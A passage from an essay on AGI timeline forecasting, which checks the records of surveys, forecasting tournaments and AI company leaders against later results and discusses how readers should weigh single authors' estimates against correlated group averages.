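The groups differ, but the table can't show which is more accurate because most of the dates are still in the future. The groups are also small. AI Impacts cut the 95 predictions to 65, mainly by removing duplicates, survey results and repeated predictions by the same person. Of those made since 2000, 13 came from AGI researchers, with a median of 2033, and 16 from other AI researchers, with a median of 2051.

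AI Impacts also compared these public statements with surveys of similar people. In about half of the comparisons, the survey dates were later, typically by around a decade, and in the rest the dates differed little. This is probably because people who expect AI soon are more eager to say so in public, while surveys also reach people who would not have volunteered a date.

### Scoring the 2016 survey

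The researchers who answered the 2016 ESPAI also forecast when AI would manage a list of narrow tasks, such as transcribing speech or winning at poker. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, Levermore (2023) checked these forecasts after almost seven years. He judged that the researchers had expected AI to manage nine of the tasks by then, and that it had managed ten. Their Brier score was 0.21 (lower is better). It would have been 0.26 if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if 1.5 times sooner.

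The researchers therefore got the overall pace about right, but they were not good at predicting which tasks would come first. If Levermore scored all 32 of the survey's narrow tasks, someone who gave each a 31% chance would also have scored 0.21, although that person would have needed to know in advance that about ten would happen. Levermore cautions that some of his verdicts were subjective, and that accuracy on these tasks may be weak evidence of accuracy on more distant ones.

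Two of the 2016 forecasts were wrong in opposite directions. According to the list in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, the researchers expected a robot to fold laundry as well as people by mid-2021. No robot could do this in 2021. The same list shows that they expected AI to match the top competitors in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for university students, in 2051. In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, on which the best human scored 90.

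### Six tasks from the 2023 survey

In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked about 39 tasks. They counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it in less than a year, whether or not any lab chose to. For six of these tasks, the table gives the year in which the combined forecast reached 50%. The published text gives the exact number of years only for tasks expected to take more than ten years to become feasible.

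| Task | 50% chance by | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Solve a long-standing mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2050 | Done |
| Routinely devise and prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal | 2045 | Partly done |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new home | 2040 | Not done |
| Find and patch a security flaw in open-source software with over 100,000 users | 2033 or earlier | Done |
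| Match the best human entrants in the Putnam | 2033 or earlier | Done |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-store employee | 2033 or earlier | Unclear |

The biggest miss is in mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems, was proved with AI in November 2026, 24 years before the forecast date. *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, December 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model disproved another famous open problem, the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, in December. Both results would easily merit publication in a top journal. The theorem task is only partly done because it also requires AI to think of the theorems itself, and people had posed both problems.

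AI could also do the security task years earlier than forecast. In October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, fixed two critical flaws that researchers had found in audits using OpenAI and Google models (The Next Web, *PHP rushes out emergency patches*, October 2026). Writing a patch for one known flaw is a small job for AI systems that can complete very large software projects.

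Progress with robots has been slower. Robots have folded clothes in demonstrations, but to meet the survey's standard they must also work as fast as an employee. Wiring a house is harder still, and in July 2026 Google DeepMind's newest robot models managed to screw in a light bulb only 36% of the time.

Researchers got the order of the milestones wrong as well as the dates. They expected AI to fold laundry before it won the Putnam, and to wire a house before it solved a great mathematical problem. They put the mathematical problem three years after HLMI, even though HLMI covers every task. AI has now solved such a problem, while robots still have trouble with light bulbs. So if AI does a task early that researchers placed after HLMI, that doesn't mean HLMI is here or will be equally early.

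A 50% date of 2050 also leaves some chance for every earlier year, so a single early success can't prove the forecast was badly calibrated. These six tasks aren't a random sample of the 39, either. Three of them involve mathematics, and the same advances in reasoning models probably account for all three.

### Forecasters' record on benchmarks

People with a proven record in forecasting have also underestimated AI. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which superforecasters and subject experts predicted developments in AI and other fields. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. Models from OpenAI and Google performed at gold-medal level in July 2025.

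According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, both groups underestimated progress on the Olympiad and on three benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts).

*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the XPT superforecasters were similarly cautious about AGI. They gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and a 50% chance of "advanced AI" by 2060. But when a follow-up survey defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully replace human labor, or change the economy just as profoundly, they gave it only a 13% chance by 2070. The errors in their benchmark forecasts are a reason to suspect that these dates are too late, but they don't show by how many years.

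The Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel, LEAP, made a similar mistake. In November and December 2025, its experts forecast the best score any AI would reach on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, so AI had reached the 2030 forecast by early 2026. The institute treats that score as a minimum for the final 2026 result.

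The forecast did miss, but the percentages make the size of the miss look more precise than it is. The benchmark's problems change over time, so later models may score lower on a different set. A reader pointed out that the hard section had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2's 33% meant five correct solutions. The top four models had previously solved one each. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve at least five out of 15 about one time in 20. When many models take the test, the best score is more likely to include some luck.

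In April and May 2026, LEAP asked about METR's 80% time horizon. When the survey opened, the longest horizon of any AI was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

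The public's forecast therefore proved too low within days, and the experts' forecast allowed for only 18 more minutes of progress in over seven months. If the horizon doubles every four months, as Kokotajlo assumes, it will grow by 18 minutes in about two weeks. The experts' forecast will very probably prove too low as well, unless Mythos was an outlier that later models struggle to beat.

The median expert also expected the horizon to reach eight hours by 2030. Growing from 1.5 hours to eight by then would take 2.4 doublings, or about one every 21 months, which is far slower than the recent trend. Superforecasters expected it to reach eight hours by 2028, and the public by 2037.

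Forecasters have been too optimistic in other cases. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* reports that when forecasts in an earlier Metaculus contest were too optimistic, they were often very wrong. The outcome fell below the forecast's 10th percentile more often than it fell between the 10th and the 50th. If the forecasts had been well calibrated, it would have fallen between the 10th and the 50th four times as often as below the 10th.

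### Predictions by the heads of AI companies

The heads of AI companies can see unreleased models, which should help them predict the near future. They also benefit when investors and customers expect rapid progress. *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026), a critical blog post by Intelligibberish, dismisses their forecasts as marketing. Their motive to exaggerate is a good reason to check the forecasts, but it doesn't make the forecasts wrong.

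Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it in a year. This was too early for the industry as a whole. Alphabet, Google's parent company and one of the heaviest users of AI, told investors in October 2025 that AI generated nearly half of its code. By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading labs, so the change Amodei predicted was happening, but more slowly than he expected.

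Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, can use any software a person can, and can work on their own for days or weeks. As of December 2026, the forecast looks partly right. AI has produced mathematics at the level the forecast described and often finishes software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. But results in mathematics don't show that AI is as capable in most disciplines, and the forecast period isn't over.

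Elon Musk, who founded xAI, has a weaker record. In April 2024, he expected AI to be smarter than the smartest human probably in 2025, and within two years at most. By March 2026, he was forecasting AGI by the end of that year, according to Intelligibberish. In early December, no system had met the Metaculus criteria for general AI, and the median forecast there was still more than three years away.

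Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* that 2026 would likely bring systems that can "figure out novel insights". OpenAI's models did so in mathematics several times that year. His forecast was easier to meet than a forecast of AGI, because one good example in any field would be enough.

Lists of failed predictions can't show how often forecasters are wrong, because they leave out the predictions that came true. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026), for example, names 29 people whose deadlines had passed by August 2026 and includes only one failed prediction for each. It also counts as a failure a statement in which Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave only the most likely date. A forecaster can give a most likely date and still think that AI will probably arrive at some other time.

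### A one-year survey with a full set of results

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, ran a survey that avoids this problem because its organizers chose the questions in advance and scored the answers regardless of the outcome. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025), 421 people responded between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025, forecasting where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI published the results.

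| Question | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
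| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good overall. Two were almost exactly right, one was too high and two were too low, with the Cybench forecast the furthest off. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, so people who answered late had less of the year's progress left to predict.

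Revenue was almost twice the median forecast. Part of the error came from the survey itself, which gave an OpenAI figure from August 2024 as the starting point. Year-end figures would have given a starting total of about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling from $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion, and revenue grew almost fivefold.

The forecasters made the opposite mistake about public opinion, expecting about 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, more than three times the real figure. Some had thought job losses and safety worries would make AI a major public issue within the year.

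Survey respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. The median estimates were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The Brier score for these estimates is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, though three questions are too few to judge forecasting skill.

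### Choosing whom to believe

Half of the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. They tended to predict higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The group with later dates did slightly better, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

This result doesn't show that timelines are unrelated to forecasting skill. Most respondents had found the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X, and 90% of them expected HLMI by 2040, including about four-fifths of the "later" group. The survey could therefore hardly compare people who say 2028 with people who say 2060, and many readers are trying to choose between forecasts that far apart.

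Even a survey with both kinds of people might not separate them. Suppose a reader trusts two forecasters equally. One expects AGI soon and gives a 60% chance that AI will pass a certain benchmark score this year. The other expects AGI much later and gives 50%. If AI passes the score, the odds in favor of the first forecaster's view rise by a factor of

0.60 / 0.50 = 1.2

and the reader's confidence in that view rises from 50% to only 55%. Ten independent results of this kind would multiply the odds by 1.2¹⁰, or about 6, and bring the reader to 86%. But benchmark results aren't independent, because one better model can raise every score at once. If the ten results are worth only two independent ones, the reader gets to 59%.

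If both forecasters had said 60%, the reader could not use the result to decide which of them to believe. This can easily happen, since people such as Lifland and Erdil disagree less about future benchmark scores than about what the scores mean for AGI.

A record of short-range forecasts is still useful for ruling people out, because someone who is repeatedly and confidently wrong about next year's AI probably doesn't understand the subject well enough to forecast AGI. Among the remaining forecasters, a small difference in rank shouldn't count for much. In the 2025 survey, for example, Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting, came third and the experienced forecaster Peter Wildeford came 14th, but that gap is no reason to prefer her date for AGI to his.

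Forecasting questions are most informative when people with short and long timelines answer them very differently. Questions about revenue come closer to this than questions about benchmarks. Someone who thinks benchmark scores greatly exaggerate how useful AI is should have expected modest sales in 2025, so the $30.4 billion counts somewhat against that view. This evidence isn't conclusive, because businesses can pay a great deal for AI that helps their employees but isn't close to replacing them.

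## How much weight a single author's estimate can bear

A timeline estimate is testimony. It shows what its author thinks, whereas benchmark scores and revenue are evidence about AI itself. An estimate is evidence about AGI only if its author would probably have given a different one had the facts been different. Most readers can't check all the reasoning behind an estimate, so they have to decide how much the estimate alone should change their minds.

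### What a statement is worth as evidence

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a statement supports a conclusion:

likelihood ratio = chance of the statement if AGI is near / chance of the statement if AGI is not near

Multiplying the odds a reader started with by this ratio gives the new odds. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 25% chance that AGI is near, meaning within five years. Those are odds of 1 to 3. The reader then learns that a tracker stands at 99%. If the tracker would have reached 99% by now with probability 0.9 if AGI is near, and 0.8 if it isn't, the ratio is 1.125 and

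new odds = 1/3 × 1.125 = 0.375

The new probability is 0.375 / 1.375, or about 27%. A figure that sounds nearly certain has changed the reader's estimate by only two percentage points. The table compares this tracker with other invented sources.

| Chance of the statement if AGI is near | Chance if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Reader moves from 25% to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | 27% |
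| 0.9 | 0.45 | 2 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 75% |
| 0.3 | 0.03 | 10 | 77% |

The source in the last row usually gives no warning even when AGI is near, but a warning from it is more informative than one from any of the other three because its false alarms are so rare.

In *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI*, Thompson adds points for promising developments and the figure never goes down, so it could easily have come close to 100% with AGI still a decade away. A likelihood ratio only slightly above 1 therefore seems reasonable, though nobody can measure the probabilities behind it.

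The ratio also depends on what the reader already knows. If AI had stalled in 2023, Thompson's figure would be well below 99%, so it contains some information about progress. Readers who follow the news already have that information, and they learn little else from the figure, because Thompson probably wouldn't have given a lower one after the same model releases if AGI were further away. A reader who had missed the last three years would learn much more from his page, but mostly from the events he lists.

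### One person makes every choice

A single author usually chooses the definition, the evidence and the number, and can change any of them without anyone else's agreement. In September 2026, Thompson wrote that the last 1% of his countdown depended on robots assembling things in several steps "at average-human reliability". In October, he wrote that it depended on "a single demonstration", which he thought looked imminent. A robot that succeeded once in 50 attempts would meet the second condition but not the first. Either condition is defensible, but a reader who sees the countdown reach 100% needs to find out which one he applied.

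Having one person in charge can also make an estimate more coherent. In the discussion of Ord's essay *Broad timelines*, a reader asked why *AI 2027* was set in 2027 when its authors' medians were later. A co-author replied that the story was meant to represent Kokotajlo's view, and that giving one person the final say "seems better than design by committee", but conceded that a date between the authors' views would probably have been reasonable too. A compromise date, though, might not have followed from anyone's reasoning. Surveys have the same weakness, since no respondent has to explain the 69-year gap between the two dates in the 2023 researcher survey.

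### No result to check

The philosophy paper *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson might use to choose between experts who disagree: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, their credentials, their interests and their track records. Goldman thinks track records may be the most useful.

Goldman's example is a prediction that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. Only a specialist can tell in advance whether it is right, but anyone there can check it on the day. If an astronomer keeps getting such predictions right, even a layperson who doesn't understand the method can infer that the astronomer has special knowledge. AGI forecasters can't build up such a record, and their results on short-range questions are weak evidence of whose AGI date is better.

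A layperson can also watch how experts argue. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, Goldman thinks the layperson has some reason to trust the first, even if the layperson can't judge the answers. He warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. In the dispute over the *AI 2027* model, someone who couldn't read the code could see that Lifland had accepted some of titotal's criticisms. That is a reason to take both seriously, but it doesn't show whether AGI is more likely in 2028 or 2045.

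*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic, arguing that laypeople can't reliably reach better-justified judgments by trying to work out which expert to trust. If that is right, no single author's AGI date should change a reader's view much. But averaging many authors' estimates doesn't avoid the problem, because someone still has to decide whose estimates are good enough to include.

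### Which authors get read

Readers mostly see estimates that editors, algorithms and friends have passed on, and an estimate of 2027 is probably shared more widely than one of 2060. This selection can make the estimates almost worthless as evidence, even if every author is honest.

Suppose 100 commentators write about AI. Each has a 15% chance of announcing that AGI is near if it is, and a 5% chance if it isn't, independently of the others. A reader who picked one commentator in advance and then heard the announcement would have a likelihood ratio of 3, enough to move from 25% to 50%. But suppose the reader learns only that at least one of the 100 has made the announcement. The chance of that is almost exactly 100% if AGI is near, and

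1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4%

if it isn't. The ratio is 1.006, and the reader stays at 25%.

Forecasters are not a random sample either, because someone who expects AGI soon has more reason to spend years studying when it will arrive. 80,000 Hours suspects this selection effect among AI company leaders, Metaculus users and the forecasting team Samotsvety. But people may also come to expect AGI soon because they have studied the evidence, and an outsider can't easily tell which explanation applies. 80,000 Hours also notes that company leaders, though too optimistic, have been among the most accurate about recent progress. Ignoring everyone with a strong interest in AI would exclude many of the people who know most about it.

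A reader can reduce the problem by choosing whom to consult before looking at the dates. Epoch AI did something similar in a review of timeline forecasts by including only those explained in detail and easy to express as probabilities. It left out Kokotajlo's forecast, then one of the earliest, because he had explained it less fully.

### Who gains from a striking figure

Thompson's countdown page advertises his newsletter, talks and consulting. The heads of AI companies have much more at stake. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of cancer drug studies that shows how much such interests can matter. Of the studies funded by nonprofits, 38% reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those funded by drug companies.

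These figures give a rough idea of how strongly a favorable report from a drug company suggests that a drug is good. Assume that both groups tested equally good drugs and that the nonprofit studies were right, so 38 of every 100 drugs deserved an unfavorable report. The company-funded studies gave only five per 100. Even if all five were deserved, 33 of the 38 poor drugs, or 87%, got a favorable report. Every good drug also got one, so the likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.87, or 1.15, about the same as for the invented tracker. The true ratio could be higher, because companies may mainly fund studies of their most promising drugs.

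A conclusion is more credible when it goes against its author's interests. An unfavorable report from a drug company would be strong evidence against the drug, and a statement by the head of an AI company that AGI was further away than expected would mean more than another prediction that it was close. But it isn't always clear which conclusion serves an author's interests. A countdown to AGI attracts attention as it rises but ends at 100%, so its author may have reasons both to raise the figure and to keep it below 100%. In November 2026, Thompson logged a new Google DeepMind robot model that had improved from 0% to 93% at closing a toolbox, but left his countdown at 99% because the model hadn't assembled anything with fasteners. He may have been rigorous or reluctant to finish the countdown, and readers can't tell which from the log.

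Skeptics may also have books and talks to sell. In *Living with Ignorance*, Guerrero considers what laypeople should do when every available expert may be biased, and suggests that they are often in this situation. Discounting only the authors with an obvious financial interest would then replace one bias with another. It is better to trust all of them somewhat less and rely more on claims that readers can check.

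### Ten estimates that count as fewer than two

How much other people's agreement supports an author's estimate depends on whether they could have made the same mistake. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Their agreement adds nothing once a reader knows the guru's opinion, however many followers there are.

The second forecaster doesn't have to agree with the first every time for this to happen. Suppose they agree 80% of the time, whether the first is right or wrong. The likelihood ratio is then 0.8 / 0.8, or 1, so their agreement adds no evidence. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". If they instead agree 80% of the time when the first is right but only 40% of the time when the first is wrong, their agreement doubles the odds that the first is right. This could happen if they used different data, or tested the first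 forecaster's argument and would have noticed a mistake.

Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that the principle behind Goldman's argument isn't true in general. One possible exception is a follower who chose carefully whom to follow. If a good engineer compares several forecasters and adopts one forecaster's date unchanged, that choice is some evidence that the forecaster is reliable, but it isn't a second estimate of the date.

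Most forecasters are neither followers nor fully independent. A simple formula covers the cases in between. Suppose n estimates are equally accurate on average, and r is the average correlation between their errors: 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if everyone makes the same error. The average of the n estimates is then as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

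For ten estimates with a correlation of 0.6, this gives 10 / 6.4, or about 1.6.

The formula comes from splitting each forecaster's error into a shared part and a private part. If r is 0.6, the shared part accounts for 60% of the variance (the average squared error) and the private part for 40%. Averaging ten forecasts cuts the private part to 4% but leaves the shared part unchanged. The average therefore has 64% of the variance of a single forecast, the same reduction as averaging about 1.6 (1 / 0.64) independent forecasts. If one forecaster is typically wrong by ten years, the average of these ten is typically wrong by eight. With ten independent forecasters, it would be about three.

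| Number of estimates | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

If the errors in a set of estimates have a correlation of r with one another, the set is equivalent to at most 1/r independent estimates, however many it contains. When r is 0.6, that limit is 1.7. Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied such limits in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and found that they tend to be "remarkably low".

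Nobody knows the value of r for AGI forecasts, because measuring it would require knowing the errors. Forecasters who give very different dates can still have correlated errors. If one says 2030, another says 2045 and AGI arrives in 2070, both forecasts were too early, perhaps for the same reason.

Readers could judge the overlap better if forecasters disclosed whose views they had relied on. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* suggests ways of doing this. In one example, a person explains that they got a median of 2030 by putting their own numbers into someone else's model after 30 minutes of reflection. Without that explanation, their estimate would look like a separate forecast.

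### Claims that the methods agree

Sarma and colleagues at RAND found that predicted AGI dates had moved earlier in expert surveys, on prediction markets and in models based on computing power. They conclude that the consistency of this shift "across independent methods strengthens the signal", though all the methods have significant limitations. They rate the shift as highly robust and specific dates as less so, with low robustness. These ratings measure how consistent and independent a signal is, not how accurate it is, so the high rating depends partly on the methods really being independent.

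The methods share several inputs. ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 researcher surveys, and between Samotsvety's forecasts in those years. METR's time horizons are an input to the AI Futures Project's models, which Metaculus users read. Forecasters of every kind see the same benchmark results. If the three methods' errors have a correlation of 0.6, the three count as about 1.4 independent methods.

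The RAND report warns that forecasters and AI labs share social networks and incentives, which can produce correlated errors, and it advises decision-makers not to treat each forecast as an independent data point to be averaged. But it also cites an "independent European policy assessment" that AGI could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040 or earlier. RAND published that assessment too, and it reviewed the same evidence, so it adds little independent support.

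The methods are more independent of each other than followers are of a guru. Most researchers who answered the 2023 survey had given little thought to AGI dates, so they are unlikely to have copied a forecasting model. Their dates still moved in the same direction as everyone else's, which is good evidence that AI progress in those years surprised many kinds of people. But because the same events surprised all these groups, their estimates aren't independent measurements of how far away AGI is.

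Epoch AI's review combines forecasts from 2023 and earlier. Epoch AI's staff weighted each forecast by how much they trusted it, and kept forecasts from explicit models separate from personal or group judgments.

| Forecast | Type | Weight | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" | Model | 50% | 2052 |
| Davidson's semi-informative priors | Model | 28% | After 2100 |
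| Three other models | Model | 22% | 2064 or later |
| Samotsvety | Judgment | 40% | 2043 |
| Metaculus | Judgment | 23% | 2039 |
| Cotra's personal forecast | Judgment | 17% | 2040 |
| Holden Karnofsky | Judgment | 12% | 2060 |
| AI Impacts' 2022 survey | Judgment | 8% | 2059 |

When Epoch AI combined the forecasts, the median was 2089 for the models and 2045 for the judgments. Cotra's model compares the computing power needed to train an AI with the amount used by a human brain or by evolution, and estimates when developers could afford it. One Epoch AI staff member gave this model 83% of the weight, while another gave it 42% and Davidson's model 50%. The models give a 41% chance of AGI or similarly transformative AI by 2050 with the first person's weights, and 26% with the second's. Pooling the forecasts therefore moved some of the influence of individual judgment from the forecasters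 to the people who chose the weights. Epoch AI warns that the result is sensitive to the weights, and even more so to the rule for combining the forecasts.

The judgments also overlap with one another and with the models. Cotra derived her personal forecast from her own model with updated inputs. Karnofsky drew on several of the models. Samotsvety's dates had moved earlier, apparently in large part because its members now relied more on models that, like Cotra's, extrapolate current AI trends. These three forecasts have 69% of the weight among the judgments. Epoch AI was right to keep judgments and models separate, since combining them would have counted Cotra's model at least twice. Even on their own, the five judgments would count as only about 1.5 independent ones if their errors had a correlation of 0.6.

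80,000 Hours compares five groups without calculating an average.

| Group | Date of estimate | 25% chance of AGI by |
|---|---|---|
| AI company leaders | January 2025 | 2026 |
| Published AI researchers | 2023 | About 2032 |
| Metaculus users | January 2025 | 2027 |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | 2022 | 2047 |
| Samotsvety | 2023 | About 2029 |

These groups overlap too, since Samotsvety's members were chosen partly for their results on Metaculus. The estimates also date from different years, which may explain some of the differences between groups.

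80,000 Hours puts some weight on every group and concludes that experts consider AGI before 2030 a realistic possibility, though many think it will take much longer. This conclusion is less vulnerable to correlated errors than an average would be, because it requires only that some well-informed people hold each view. 80,000 Hours defends acting on it with an analogy: if 30% of experts say an airplane will explode and 70% say it won't, their disagreement doesn't justify boarding. The advice is sensible, but how worried passengers should be depends on whether the 30% inspected the airplane separately or all read the same report.

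### When one author is the better guide

If ten overlapping estimates contain little more information than one, there is more reason to rely on a single author who has thought hard about the question. Such an author can state a definition, connect it to evidence and derive a date. A critic can then follow each step, as titotal did with the *AI 2027* model, but can't check the reasoning of a survey respondent who gave only three dates.

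A single author can also respond to news within weeks, while the newest published answers from AI Impacts' surveys are three years old. Authors who forecast for a living can spend months on one question, while respondents to those surveys spend about 15 minutes on all the questions.

Some authors also try to keep their forecasts independent. In the discussion of *Broad timelines*, one forecaster gave a 50% chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development within five years. The forecaster said this was close to a personal view, with little adjustment for other experts' views, to avoid "deference cascades", in which people adopt one another's estimates until nobody knows where they came from. Full adjustment would have made the forecast somewhat wider and its median later. An estimate given this way may be slightly worse as a best guess, but it is more useful to a reader who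 plans to combine several.

There are good reasons to read single authors, but research on group judgment shows that an average is often more accurate than the individual judgments behind it. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) describes a 1924 experiment in which Gordon had 200 people rank ten objects by weight. A typical person's ranking had a correlation of 0.41 with the true order, while the average of all the rankings had a correlation of 0.94.

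Averaging helps most when the truth lies between the estimates. Suppose one forecaster says 2030, another says 2050 and AGI arrives in 2042. They are wrong by 12 and 8 years, but their average, 2040, is wrong by only 2. If AGI arrives in 2060 instead, they are wrong by 30 and 10 years, and their average is wrong by 20, which is no better than the mean of their errors. The review *Forecasting* (2020) explains that an average can't do worse than the average expert, and that it does much better when the experts' errors fall on both sides of the truth.

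Experts' errors often don't cancel out. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) used a long-running survey of professional economic forecasters to test the assumption that individual judgments scatter evenly around the true value, and rejected it. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) cites an experiment showing that when people can see one another's predictions, the predictions become more correlated and the group can become less accurate. Gordon's subjects were judging weights they could compare for themselves, but AGI forecasters read one another's work, and all six of the pre-1980 predictions that gave a date were too early.

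Whether to follow one careful author or the average of several others can depend on how correlated the others' errors are. Suppose the careful author is typically wrong by 10 years, and ten less careful authors are each typically wrong by 15. If the ten make independent errors, their average is typically wrong by less than 5 years, so it is the better guide. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, their average is typically wrong by 12 years, and the single author does better.

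But readers would have to know that this author's typical error is a third smaller than the others', and no AGI forecaster has a track record that could show this. *Forecasting* recommends following one expert only when some members of the group are clearly much better than the rest. It also describes a compromise, which is to use a small group whose members meet a minimum level of expertise. For AGI, a reader could choose a few authors who reason from different evidence, such as Kokotajlo, who extrapolates measures of AI ability, and Erdil, who doubts that benchmarks reflect what jobs require. Two people who disagree about what counts as evidence are less likely to make the same mistake than ten who all extrapolate time horizons.

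### What to take from such a source

The most valuable thing an author can offer is an argument readers can check for themselves, because its strength doesn't depend on the author's reliability. In Erdil's argument about limited computing power, for example, readers can put in their own figure for how long experiments take, without deciding whether Erdil is a good forecaster.

Dated facts are also useful if readers check the details behind the headline. In September 2026, Thompson logged that GPT-6 Astra "scores 80% in IKEA furniture assembly builds". According to the same entry, the model didn't assemble anything. Epoch AI's staff built three pieces of furniture and took 60 photographs of them, sometimes after making deliberate mistakes, and the model had to find the mistakes or explain the next step. The best score ten months earlier was 28%, so the result shows real progress in understanding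 pictures and instructions.

An author's interpretation of a fact needs checking separately from the fact itself. In October, Thompson reported that Google's Gemini 4 Argon gave invented answers to 15% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, and concluded that it met the human standard for truthfulness. But his evidence about humans was mainly research on how often people lie, which is different from how often they guess when they don't know. A reader can therefore accept the 15% figure and still reject the comparison with humans.

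The direction in which an author's dates move can be more informative than the dates themselves. If an author's dates are always ten years too early but the definition and method stay the same, a move to an earlier date still shows that the evidence has changed. The direction is informative for Kokotajlo and Lifland, whose medians have moved both ways, as long as the reader checks that the definition stayed the same. It isn't informative for Thompson's countdown, which only goes up. If several authors move their dates after the same METR result, those moves reflect a single piece of evidence.

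An author's date is least useful on its own, without the rest of the forecast. Kokotajlo is known for expecting AGI soon, but according to figures quoted in the discussion of *Broad timelines*, he gives transformative AI a 28% chance of arriving during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later still. A reader can use these probabilities without fully accepting them. Suppose the reader's own estimate is a 25% chance by January 2033, when the next term ends. Kokotajlo's is 63%. If the reader gives his forecast a fifth of the weight and their own the rest, the result is

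0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 63% = 33%
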